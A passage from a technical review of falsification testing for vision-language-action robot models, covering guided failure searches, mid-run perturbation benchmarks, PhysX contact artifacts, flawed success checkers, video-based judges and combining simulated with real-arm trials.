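At run 80, the program would choose C, which will probably pass but is far from any scene already run. At run 120 it would choose B, and at run 180 it would choose A, although A is only a centimetre from a scene it has already run. The sorting algorithm would choose B at every stage, because B is the most distant candidate that is more likely to fail than pass.

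The score resembles an acquisition function in Bayesian optimisation, but uses distance instead of the model's uncertainty. A random forest suits this problem better than a standard Gaussian process in one respect, because it can split the scenes by object without treating a sponge as lying between a can and an apple. The distance is less suitable because it combines object, position and orientation in one number, so its meaning depends on their units. A robustness score that combines metres with newtons has a similar problem.

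### Results on four models

The experiment used four VLAs: OpenVLA, π0, GR00T-N1.6 and EO-1. In SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot set-ups, each model had to pick up one of seven objects placed within a 45 by 40 centimetre area. The search varied the object, its position and its orientation. It did not vary the lighting, the camera or the wording of the instruction, so it covered only a small part of a VLA's input space.

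Each search had 200 runs, and the researchers repeated it ten times. The table gives the median failure rate.

| Model | Random | Distance only | Sorting, random forest | Weighted score, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

The surrogate accounts for nearly all of the gain. Choosing scenes by distance alone raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points over random selection, while the better of the two random-forest methods raised it by 20 to 30 points on every model except OpenVLA. Versions with a single decision tree also did far better than distance alone.

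The small benefit from distance alone isn't surprising. Spreading tests out makes a search less likely to miss a small cluster of failures, which matters most when the aim is to find the first failure. But random selection already finds one in about three runs on average for GR00T-N1.6 and about two for π0. Every method in the table would have a falsification rate of practically 100 per cent within 200 runs, so the methods can be compared only by failure rate.

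OpenVLA fails in 95.3 per cent of random runs, so a better search could find failures only slightly more often. The program also can't train its surrogate until a run succeeds, which takes about 21 random runs on average at that failure rate.

### What the lower success rate means

*FATE-VLA* summarises its result for GR00T-N1.6 as a fall in success rate from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent. Both figures are for the same model, but the first is for random scenes and the second is for scenes that the sorting algorithm selected as likely failures.

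The second figure doesn't estimate ordinary performance. Suppose, for example, that the model fails in 60 per cent of scenes on one half of the table and 11.2 per cent on the other. Random scenes would give a failure rate of 35.6 per cent, but a search that learned to use only the worse half would approach 60 per cent. A user whose objects appear all over the table should still expect about 36 per cent.

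The second figure also depends on the search. With the weighted score, GR00T-N1.6 succeeded in 37.2 per cent of runs, and a different budget would give a different rate. Success rates under a failure search are therefore not a fair way to rank two models unless both ran exactly the same scenes. Even then, scenes chosen to make one model fail would put it at a disadvantage.

The fall shows that the failures follow a pattern. If they were scattered at random, a surrogate trained on earlier runs could not predict later ones, and the guided search would have done no better than random sampling.

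### How varied the failures are

A search could raise the model's failure rate by repeating almost the same scene. *FATE-VLA* checks for this with two measures. Trajectory coverage under failure counts only the regions reached in failed runs, and failed object coverage is the share of the seven objects on which the model failed at least once.

On GR00T-N1.6, trajectory coverage under failure rose from 78.2 per cent with random selection to 83.0 per cent with the sorting algorithm. But the sorting algorithm also found about 131 failures in 200 runs, against about 71 for random selection. More failures usually cover more trajectories even if each one adds less, so comparing equal numbers of failures would be fairer. The sorting algorithm's failures also involved fewer objects, with failed object coverage falling from 95.7 to 84.8 per cent. The weighted score raised that coverage to 97.1 per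 cent, so it looks like the better choice for this model, even though it found slightly fewer failures.

The coverage measure is also not entirely clear, but it probably reflects where the object went during the run as well as where it started. If it counted only starting positions, the model would make no difference, yet random scenes covered 66.8 per cent of positions with OpenVLA and between 82 and 87 per cent with the other models. If it does include movement, a model that rarely moves the object will score lower.

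### Scenes far from the training data

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pool of random scenes from VLATest and selects those least like the model's training data, without first learning from failures. It compares scenes by the model's internal state just before the model outputs an action, so it needs access to both that internal state and the training data.

For a model that chooses from a list of possible actions, the program finds the most similar training examples and adds up how strongly they support each action, giving closer examples more weight. The uncertainty is the support for the best alternative divided by the support for the model's own choice. For example, if the support were 0.4 for the best alternative and 0.5 for the model's choice, the uncertainty would be 0.8. If those values were 0.6 and 0.3, it would be 2. The program keeps the most uncertain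 scenes and removes near-duplicates.

The researchers tested OpenVLA, RT-1-X and π0.5 on 100 selected scenes for each of four tasks, and the models failed 1,108 of the 1,200 tests (92.3 per cent). OpenVLA and RT-1-X also failed most tests on random scenes, 669 of 800 (83.6 per cent), compared with 723 of 800 (90.4 per cent) on the selected ones. The 6.8-point difference is too large to be chance, but it is a modest gain for a method that needs the training data.

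It is also smaller than the difference between two random baselines. In the original VLATest experiment, the same two models failed about 94 per cent of random scenes across the same four tasks. The two experiments presumably used different settings or model versions. A reported failure rate therefore means little without a random baseline from the same experiment. π0.5 failed 385 of 400 selected scenes, but it has no such baseline because VLATest doesn't support that model.

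The selected scenes did cover more of the table, with trajectory coverage of 82.7 per cent compared with 63.8 per cent for random scenes. The random figure is again about what 100 random placements on 100 cells would give.

### Retraining on repaired failures

Liao and colleagues then used the failures to create training data. A separate vision-language model examined each failed run and planned a correction from a library of 16 skills, such as retrying a grasp or changing the gripper's width. Conventional motion software carried out the plan in simulation. If the corrected run succeeded, the researchers added it to the VLA's training data.

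The three models passed 92 of 1,200 tests before retraining and 683 of 1,200 newly generated tests afterwards. Part of the gain may be due to easier scenes in the new tests. If the new scenes were random, the original OpenVLA and RT-1-X would have passed about 16 per cent of them instead of 10. But the retrained versions passed 56 per cent, so most of the improvement is probably real. How much the choice of training scenes contributed is less clear, since successful runs from ordinary random scenes might have taught the models nearly as much.

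The team also tested π0.5 on a real Franka arm in 80 scenes that matched simulated ones. The original model failed every time, and the retrained one succeeded 46 times. This is good evidence that training in simulation helped the real arm. It is weaker evidence that the failure search was accurate, because a model that fails in every scene would appear to confirm any prediction of failure.

### Quality-diversity search

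FATE-VLA and VLAMotor add variety as a correction to a search for failures, whereas quality-diversity search makes variety a goal from the start. Its best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible scenes into cells and keeps the best scene found in each cell, where "best" can mean most likely to expose a failure. It creates new scenes by making small changes to the stored ones. The stored scenes then form a map of failures across the whole range of possible scenes.

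In *VoxelSBFL*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) applied MAP-Elites to a simulated arm. The team, which also developed FATE-VLA, tested EO-1, GR00T-N1.6, π0 and SpatialVLA on the pick-up task. They divided the object's starting positions into a 25-by-25 grid, with each cell less than 2 centimetres across. The score favoured failures but also included how close the arm came to the object, which helped the search distinguish between runs with the same result. Three of the four versions of the search used a decision tree or a random forest to choose among new scenes.

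The grid has 625 cells, but each search had only 200 or 400 runs, so at least a third of the cells would stay empty even if a search never visited the same cell twice. A coarser grid would work better with so few runs. With 100 cells, 400 runs would allow about four per cell.

The researchers used these searches to produce 96,000 varied runs for a study of failure prediction. They divided the space around the arm into 2-centimetre cubes and counted how many failed and successful runs passed through each one. They scored each new run by the cube on its path most strongly associated with failure. A failed run scored higher than a successful one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent for the best existing measure of unsteady motion and 50 per cent for guessing.

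This supports the idea that failures depend partly on where the arm has to go. The prediction is too weak to replace the simulator, and it requires the arm's path, which is known only after the run. But a tester could place new objects so that the arm would have to cross the suspicious cubes. The map worked less well on a different task, moving one object near another, so a tester may need a separate map for each task.

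*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) also applies this family of methods to VLAs.

### How many runs guidance saves

To make the failure rates from FATE-VLA and VLAMotor easier to compare, the table shows roughly how many random runs would find as many failures as each guided search did. For each model, it uses the better of FATE-VLA's two random-forest methods.

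| Search | Guided runs | Failures found | Random runs for the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FATE-VLA*, GR00T-N1.6 | 200 | 131 | 367 |
| *FATE-VLA*, EO-1 | 200 | 120 | 327 |
| *FATE-VLA*, π0 | 200 | 147 | 273 |
| *FATE-VLA*, OpenVLA | 200 | 195 | 205 |
| Liao and colleagues, OpenVLA and RT-1-X | 800 | 723 | 865 |

At 20 seconds a run, guidance saves nearly an hour on GR00T-N1.6 and less than two minutes on OpenVLA. The saving is worthwhile if the tester wants many failures, for example as training data.

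Guided search could matter more for models that rarely fail, but a surrogate needs failures to learn from. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates of 94.5 to 98.4 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, on the LIBERO benchmark's standard tasks. At 98.4 per cent, FATE-VLA's program would need about 62 random runs on average to find its first failure, almost a third of its budget. A graded score would let the guided search start sooner.

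### Changes during a run

All the searches above fix the scene before the robot starts to move. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the scene changes partway through the task. Its eight kinds of change include moving the target, shifting the camera, switching the lighting and inserting an obstacle.

Each of the 8,000 cases consists of two runs. In the first, nothing unexpected happens. In the second, the simulator repeats the same actions until the gripper comes near the object, then makes one change and lets the model continue. Because the two runs are identical up to that point, differences in how the model began the task can't affect the comparison.

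Success rates fell for all 14 models after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Among the newer models, π0.5 fell from 79.7 to 65.7 per cent and GR00T N1.7 from 69.3 to 50.0. SmolVLA had the smallest fall, from 26.1 to 15.0 per cent, but only because it had solved few cases to begin with. It failed more than half of those cases after the change.

Moving the target lowered the success rate most for 11 of the models. This is partly because many VLAs plan several movements at once and carry them out before processing a new image, so the arm may keep reaching for where the object used to be. However, Zhang and colleagues tried several intervals between images on four models, and in every setting the success rate was still at least 11 points lower with a change than without one. For two of the models, processing images more often lowered the overall success rate.

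A change partway through a run can be easier to handle than the same change at the start. π0.5 succeeded in 79.5 per cent of cases when the camera never moved, 55.3 per cent when it moved during the run, and 51.3 per cent when it was in its new position from the beginning. The arm apparently made useful progress with the original view before the camera moved.

Zhang and colleagues chose the cases without looking at any model's results, so the success rates are averages over a fixed set of scenes and do not have the bias of a failure search. The benchmark has two fixed versions of each kind of change, such as two different camera shifts. π0.5's success rate differed by 35.6 points between the two camera versions, though the shifts may not explain all of this because the versions used different scenes. A search over the size and timing of a change would probably find much worse cases than the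 benchmark's averages.

Liu and colleagues ran six models on LIBERO tasks, saved the simulator's state after something went wrong, and used these states to build 2,178 tests in which a model has to recover and finish the task. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.6 per cent of ordinary runs but only 15.6 per cent of the recovery tests. Every test starts after a failure, so the second figure doesn't measure ordinary performance.

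Retraining helped much less here than for VLAMotor. People demonstrated 3,184 recoveries by remote control, but adding them to the training data raised the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5 by at most 7.3 points on any group of tasks. Recovering from a dropped or displaced object may be harder to learn than completing a task from the start. VLAMotor's models also failed almost every scene before retraining, so extra training in the same simulator could account for much of their improvement.

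## Whether a simulated failure is real

Every counterexample depends on the physics engine that computed the run and the success checker that classified it as a failure. If either is wrong, the controller may not be at fault. The validation step in the ARCH-COMP contest doesn't rule this out, because it only confirms that an input violates the requirement in the simulated model.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the eight-task Isaac Sim experiment, describe a clear case of a failure caused by the simulator in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. A robot model called LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. Within one physics step of 4 milliseconds, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure. The jump is too brief for the camera to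 capture, so the recording doesn't show its cause.

### Finding motion that nothing explains

The team's auditing tool, SIMUGUARD, records the position, speed and contacts of every object at every physics step. It works with the LIBERO, RoboTwin, RoboCasa, RoboDojo and RoboLab benchmarks, on which the team tested more than ten models. Some were VLAs, and others, including LingBot-VA, were world action models, which predict future video together with the robot's movements.

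SIMUGUARD looks for contact artifacts, which are sudden movements that start at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity can account for. Detection has three stages:

1. Find an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres a second, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres a second in one step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres within 240 milliseconds, and either fly free or stay in violent contact with its container.
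2. Compare the object's peak speed with √(2gΔz), the speed it would gain by falling freely through the height Δz that it dropped. Discard the event unless the peak speed is more than 1.5 times as high.
3. Look for a body that touched both the robot and the object, such as a basket that the robot pushed. Discard the event if the object's peak speed was less than 1.5 times the speed of that body.

A can that drops 5 centimetres reaches about 1 metre a second, so the second stage would keep the event only if the can moved faster than about 1.5 metres a second.

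A person still has to check the flagged runs. On the can-and-basket task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, but on RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26 and 30 per cent of the checked flags, respectively, were real artifacts. The tool seems to miss few artifacts, since the engineers found only one in 200 unflagged runs.

Recording also adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds to each physics step in the simulator that RoboTwin uses, or roughly 9 to 15 seconds over a five-second run of 1,250 steps. A tester could save only the motor commands during a search and then audit replays of the counterexamples.

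### Replaying a run with one setting changed

SIMUGUARD replays a run bit for bit by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and applying the recorded motor commands from the first physics step. In PhysX, a run restarted partway through from a saved state drifts from the recording by millimetres to centimetres once objects are touching. A falsification program should save each run's motor commands as well as its initial configuration, because many policies choose their actions partly at random, so running the policy again is not an exact replay.

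The tool can then repeat the run with one simulation setting changed, starting 0.1 seconds before the artifact. Everything before that point stays identical, so any difference in the outcome comes from the change. One useful setting is PhysX's maximum depenetration velocity, which limits how fast the engine pushes overlapping objects apart. The table shows how three changes affected LingBot-VA's runs that had artifacts on the can-and-basket task.

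| Change | Failed runs that now passed | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

With more solver iterations, over half of the failed runs passed, even though the can still shot off at about 11 metres a second. Sometimes an ejected can lands back in the basket, so a small change to its path can turn a failure into a success. A tester should therefore check that the abnormal movement has gone, because a pass alone doesn't identify the cause. In a control test, the speed cap changed none of the outcomes of 133 runs without artifacts.

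### A false contact in PhysX

Zhou and colleagues traced the ejections to a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. When the can flew out, the engine typically reported a 21.5-millimetre overlap between the can and the basket wall. In 35 traced runs, the two pieces supposedly in contact were about 15 millimetres apart.

To find the distance between two shapes, the engine works with triangles. It treats a triangle with corners a, b and c as degenerate, meaning too small to use, when

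|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The length of the cross product ab × ac is twice the triangle's area, so the threshold corresponds to an area of about 1.7 square centimetres. Small pieces of a thin wall fall below it. The engine then removes the whole false overlap in one step, and moving 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres a second.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, or about 0.06 square millimetres. The team ran the distance calculation outside the simulator on the recorded positions of 20 false contacts. It reproduced all 20 with the old threshold and none with the new one.

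MuJoCo instead removes an overlap between objects gradually, over several steps. When the team placed the can in its basket in 300 resting positions, PhysX ejected it in 91 per cent of them and MuJoCo in 5 per cent. Artifacts were also rare in the two MuJoCo benchmarks, with two in 400 LIBERO runs and five in 300 RoboCasa runs. Rerunning a counterexample in a second engine is therefore a useful check, although two engines can also give different results for ordinary contacts.

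Upgrading PhysX may not remove every artifact. In RoboDojo, which runs on Isaac Sim, the GPU version of PhysX also returned false contacts whose cause the team has not yet found. In RoboLab, objects sometimes stuck to an open gripper or passed through it.

### How many failures came from the simulator

Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, 52 of LingBot-VA's 190 failures (27 per cent) contained an artifact. Five tasks that involve thin-walled containers accounted for 40 of these 52, out of 44 failures on those tasks.

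An artifact doesn't always decide the outcome. When the team replayed those 40 failures with the speed cap, 21 passed. The other 19 are hard to classify because the commands recorded after the ejection were the model's response to a can that had flown away, and they may not suit a scene in which the can stayed in place. Artifacts had also helped some runs succeed, as ten of 19 successful runs with an artifact failed on replay. Overall, the corrections raised the success rate on the five tasks from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent.

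New runs in a repaired engine avoid the problem of outdated commands. With the smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on the five tasks, compared with 89 in the original engine. The repair made almost no difference on 39 other tasks, where LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 runs, compared with 721 in the original engine.

RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. The benchmark skips any scene in which its demonstration fails, and 16 of the 22 scenes it skipped on the can-and-basket task contained an ejection. Thirteen of the demonstrations passed with the speed cap. A scripted controller that knows the exact object positions is therefore a useful control. If it fails in the same way as the learned controller, the simulator is the most likely cause.

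The effect on model rankings is less clear. On the five container tasks, a VLA called HyVLA originally led LingBot-VA by 90.0 to 83.1 per cent. Excluding runs with artifacts put LingBot-VA ahead, by 98.0 to 95.6 per cent. In the repaired engine, HyVLA succeeded in 94 of its first 100 runs and 196 of another 200, so the two models are probably about equal. Across five models, the repaired engine produced the same ranking as a real robot, whereas the original engine had put HyVLA first. On RoboDojo, however, correcting for artifacts did not change the order of eight models, and the rank correlation with real-robot success stayed at 0.81.

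### Whether a search favours simulator errors

A search for low scores may find simulator errors disproportionately often. This is an inference, because the SIMUGUARD audit used fixed benchmark scenes rather than a search.

One reason is that ejections can produce extreme scores. In the test with 300 resting positions, PhysX typically threw the can about 1.5 metres. If the requirement limits the final distance from the target, an ejection scores around −1.5, while a narrow violation might score −0.003. A search that continues past the first violation would rank the ejection as by far the worst failure. A surrogate model trained on pass/fail labels learns where failures occur regardless of their cause, so it might direct more and more runs to containers with thin walls.

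Simulator errors make up a larger share of failures as the controller improves. Suppose errors in the physics engine cause 1 per cent of runs to fail. If the controller itself fails in another 20 per cent, the engine causes about one failure in 21. If the controller fails in only another 0.5 per cent, the engine causes two failures in three.

A search that chooses initial configurations can also create errors by starting objects inside each other, because PhysX may then push them apart violently. Even in LIBERO, a carefully prepared benchmark, 650 of 2,000 stored starting states placed objects inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 millimetres deep. Those objects came to rest before the model acted, and the model's success rate hardly changed. A search could find overlaps with worse effects, so it should reject overlapping configurations before a run starts, as MARTENS does for its boxes.

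Simulator artifacts tend to appear abruptly, so a search method that follows a slope might find them no more often than random sampling does. Testers could settle this by running both kinds of search on the same controller and comparing the share of counterexamples that contain artifacts.

### When the success checker is wrong

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success checkers of 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. Developers often test a checker on a scripted demonstration, which shows only that it accepts one correct way to do the task. A learned controller may stop halfway or finish the task differently.

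A phantom success is a run that passes the check without fulfilling the instruction, which hides a real counterexample from the falsification search. A silent failure is a run that fulfils the instruction but fails the check, which produces a false counterexample.

The team's tool, SimAudit, uses a language model to describe what the instruction requires and, separately, what the checker's code accepts. Where the two descriptions differ, the model proposes a state that the checker might misclassify and writes a short program to produce it in the simulator. SimAudit then runs the unmodified checker. A second model, given images of the scene but not the code, assesses whether the robot has fulfilled the instruction.

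The first model proposed 568 states, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. Image review and deduplication left 61 defects: 40 phantom successes and 21 silent failures. Two people confirmed all 61. They found no valid defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases, but this doesn't show how many defects the model failed to propose.

| Cause | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | A bottle counts as shaken when the robot has only lifted it |
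| Indirect signal | 16 | An object counts as placed once the gripper receives the command to open, even if it is still holding the object |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | Two bottles must end up at the centre of the table, though the instruction only says to pick them up |
| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| Verdict too early | 3 | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling |

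Song and colleagues repaired the checkers by measuring contact forces instead of gripper commands and by matching the conditions to the instruction. They also required success to last one second, which in signal temporal logic means replacing ◇φ with ◇□[0,1]φ. They then scored the same runs with the original and repaired checkers. The table shows five of the results.

| Model and benchmark | Original success rate | Repaired success rate | Successes reversed | Failures reversed |
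|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, RoboCasa365 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| Rex-M1, RoboDojo | 35.5% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| VPP, RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

The last column matters most for falsification because it gives the share of recorded failures that the repaired checker accepted. That share was at most 3.9 per cent for any model on RoboTwin 2.0 or RoboCasa365, but reached 13.0 per cent on RoboDojo. The rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

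Errors on single tasks can be much larger than the averages suggest. In one task the robot must press a bell, and the X-VLA model often stopped above the bell without touching it. Its success rate fell from 95 to 20 per cent with the repaired checker. A falsification search using the original checker would have missed nearly all of those failures.

### Failures that the robot reports as successes

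A simulated checker can read the exact position of every object, but a real arm has to detect success from its sensors. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) tested which sensors reveal a failure after the robot reports success. The study simulated two tasks for a pair of arms, passing a cube from one to the other and inserting a peg.

Bedi shifted the objects and changed their friction to cause failures, then kept 500 runs per task that a simple check of the joint data had marked as successful. Of these, 47.6 per cent of the cube runs and 31.8 per cent of the peg runs had actually failed. These shares don't estimate how often failed runs on real robots are marked as successful, because Bedi induced the failures and deliberately used a crude check.

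A classifier that used joint speeds detected 97 per cent of the false successes on the cube task, but only 65 per cent on the peg task. A classifier that used the final camera image detected 99 and 94 per cent. The joint-speed classifier would probably do worse on a real robot, because it relied on differences of about one part in a thousand, which sensor noise would hide. A camera is therefore a much better way to confirm a missed insertion on hardware.

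### Judging runs from video

Writing and checking a separate rule for every task takes a lot of work. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) instead give a vision-language model frames from a video and ask it whether the robot completed the instruction. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 1,032 videos of simulated runs, half successful and half failed.

In the table, precision is the share of runs the model classified as successful that had really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the model classified as successful. The last column, calculated from these two figures, gives the share of "failure" verdicts that were correct.

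| Model and task | Precision | Recall | Correct "failure" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, move near | 84% | 25% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1, pick up | 78% | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1, put in | 98% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1, put on | 96% | 75% | 79% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, move near | 56% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, pick up | 61% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, put in | 78% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, put on | 67% | 87% | 82% |

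These shares would fall sharply for a controller that rarely fails. On the pick-up task, GPT-4.1 identified about 84 per cent of failures but also labelled 46 per cent of successful runs as failures. If only 5 per cent of runs failed, about nine in ten of its "failure" labels would be wrong.

The models' confidence did little to help find the errors, since both were almost certain of nearly every verdict and their uncertainty correlated only weakly with their mistakes. They sometimes accepted a run in which the arm almost finished the task or moved the wrong can. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 test, FailBench, in which the best detector of this kind had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

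VISOR costs about three cents and takes about seven seconds per video, so it could sort a large number of runs for human review. It shouldn't be used on its own to confirm a counterexample.

### Generating a check for each step

*MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write checking code. The system breaks an instruction into small tasks and writes a condition for each one using the simulator's functions. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the robot must open the fridge and pick up the bottle in either order, then put the bottle inside, and then close the door. Other models review the code and send it back for correction.

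A step-by-step check can identify where a run went wrong and catch a run that reached the right end state by accident. For example, the robot might drop an object beside a cabinet and then push it inside by closing the door.

The team tested MANGO on 340 simulated runs from two benchmarks, 204 of them failures. The generated checks found about as many failures as the benchmarks' own checkers and accurately identified the failed step. However, this comparison relies on the benchmark checkers being largely correct. SimAudit's results are a reason for caution, because a generated check could agree with a faulty checker by repeating its mistake.

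### Comparing related runs

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then compares the runs with and without the change. The tester therefore doesn't need to judge whether either run is correct on its own. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) defines five relations between input changes and their expected effects.

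Three of the changes should leave the arm's path almost the same: replacing a verb with a synonym, adding an object far from the target, and slightly changing the light. Negating the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") should change the path clearly. Moving the target object should change the path by a similar amount, which the team writes as

α·‖Δp‖ ≤ D ≤ β·‖Δp‖.

Here ‖Δp‖ is the distance the object moved and D is the Fréchet distance between the two paths. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk one path while their dog walks the other, with neither turning back. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, for example, moving an apple 10 centimetres should change the path by 5 to 20 centimetres.

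Valle and colleagues applied the relations to 9,320 pairs of runs with five VLAs, two simulated robots and four tasks. They found several kinds of failure, not only uncompleted tasks. They recommend using several relations together with ordinary checkers and choosing the thresholds carefully.

A broken relation doesn't necessarily mean that the task failed, since the arm may have taken a different but equally good path. Both runs may also fail in the same way and still satisfy the relation. The threshold has to allow for random variation, so a tester could run the same scene several times and use the differences between those paths as a baseline.

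### Combining simulated and real runs

The methods described so far can find errors in the simulation or its checks, but only tests on a real arm can show whether a failure happens there too. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones to estimate a controller's average real-world score. They run some scenes both on the arm and in simulation, and use the differences to correct the simulator's average. In its simplest form, the estimate is

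average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score).

The estimate adds a correction from the paired runs to the average of a large set of additional simulated runs. Suppose the additional runs average 0.68, and the paired runs average 0.55 on the arm and 0.65 in simulation. The correction is 0.55 − 0.65 = −0.10, so the estimate is 0.68 − 0.10 = 0.58.

The method, SureSim, also gives a confidence interval. A 90 per cent interval will contain the true average at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever the number of trials. This holds even if the simulator is poor, though the interval will be wider. The guarantee requires the scenes to be random draws from the conditions of interest and the scores to have known limits. A tester therefore can't use counterexamples from a guided search as the paired runs, because the search selects scenes where the controller fails.

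The simulator is useful only if it predicts the real results well enough. If real and simulated scores each have variance s² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is

2s²(1 − ρ).

This is smaller than s² only if ρ is above 0.5. In experiments with a Franka Panda arm, simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally narrow interval by over 25 per cent when the correlation was 0.72, and by over 20 per cent when it was 0.59. In a third experiment the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulations did not reduce the number.

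The experiments only approximately met the conditions for the guarantee. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took the additional simulated objects from a different collection, because no large set of matching real and simulated objects was available.

### Averages and individual failures

A simulator can predict the average success rate well and still be wrong about which scenes fail. Suppose a controller fails at 20 of 100 hole positions in simulation and at 20 of the same 100 on the real arm. The success rates match exactly, but if the two sets of failures are unrelated, only about four positions will be in both. Similarly, a simulator can rank several models correctly without predicting any particular failure.

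Badithela and colleagues say that predicting the real outcome from one specific starting position is extremely challenging. Even repeated trials on the real arm can end differently, because small changes in lighting or object placement affect the controller. To get a more stable prediction, they averaged 20 simulated runs that started within a 2-centimetre square around each real starting point.

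A tester has to run matching scenes on real hardware to measure how often simulated failures recur there. VLAMotor's test on a real arm doesn't give a useful rate because the original model failed in every scene. The real-image test of MARTENS doesn't give one either, because the arms didn't move.

A more informative experiment would also test the real arm on scenes that the controller passed in simulation. Suppose 15 of 20 simulated failures recur on the real arm, a recurrence rate of 75 per cent. The simulator predicts individual failures well if only three of 20 simulated successes also fail there, but it barely predicts them if 14 do, even though the recurrence rate is the same.

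### Confirming a counterexample

A tester can check a counterexample in the following order, leaving the most expensive step until last.

1. Replay the saved motor commands from the first physics step. If the replay doesn't match the recording, fix this first, because otherwise the tester can't attribute a later difference to a changed setting. Then run the controller itself about 20 times from the same starting state to see how often it fails.
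2. Look for sudden movement at a contact, and change one solver setting at a time. In PhysX, start with the cap on separation speed, then try a newer version or a different engine. If the abnormal movement disappears and the run passes, the engine is probably at fault. Run the controller again with the repaired physics, since the saved commands may no longer suit the scene. A scripted controller in the same scene provides a further check.
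3. Inspect the verdict. Read the instruction, watch the run from several angles, and continue for at least a second after the checker gives its result. Compare the measured positions and contact forces with the conditions in the checker's code, and look for conditions that the instruction doesn't mention.
4. Perturb the input by about as much as the real set-up is likely to vary. If the hole's position is accurate to 2 millimetres, try 20 positions within that distance. A failure at 18 of them should be possible to reproduce on hardware. A failure at only one will be hard to reproduce, though a controller with many such isolated failures could still be unreliable.
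5. Try the scene on the real arm several times, with a force limit if a collision is possible, and use a camera to judge the result. Include a similar scene that passed in simulation. If the arm succeeds in all ten trials of the suspected failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate in that scene is still about 26 per cent, so a serious collision risk would justify many more trials.
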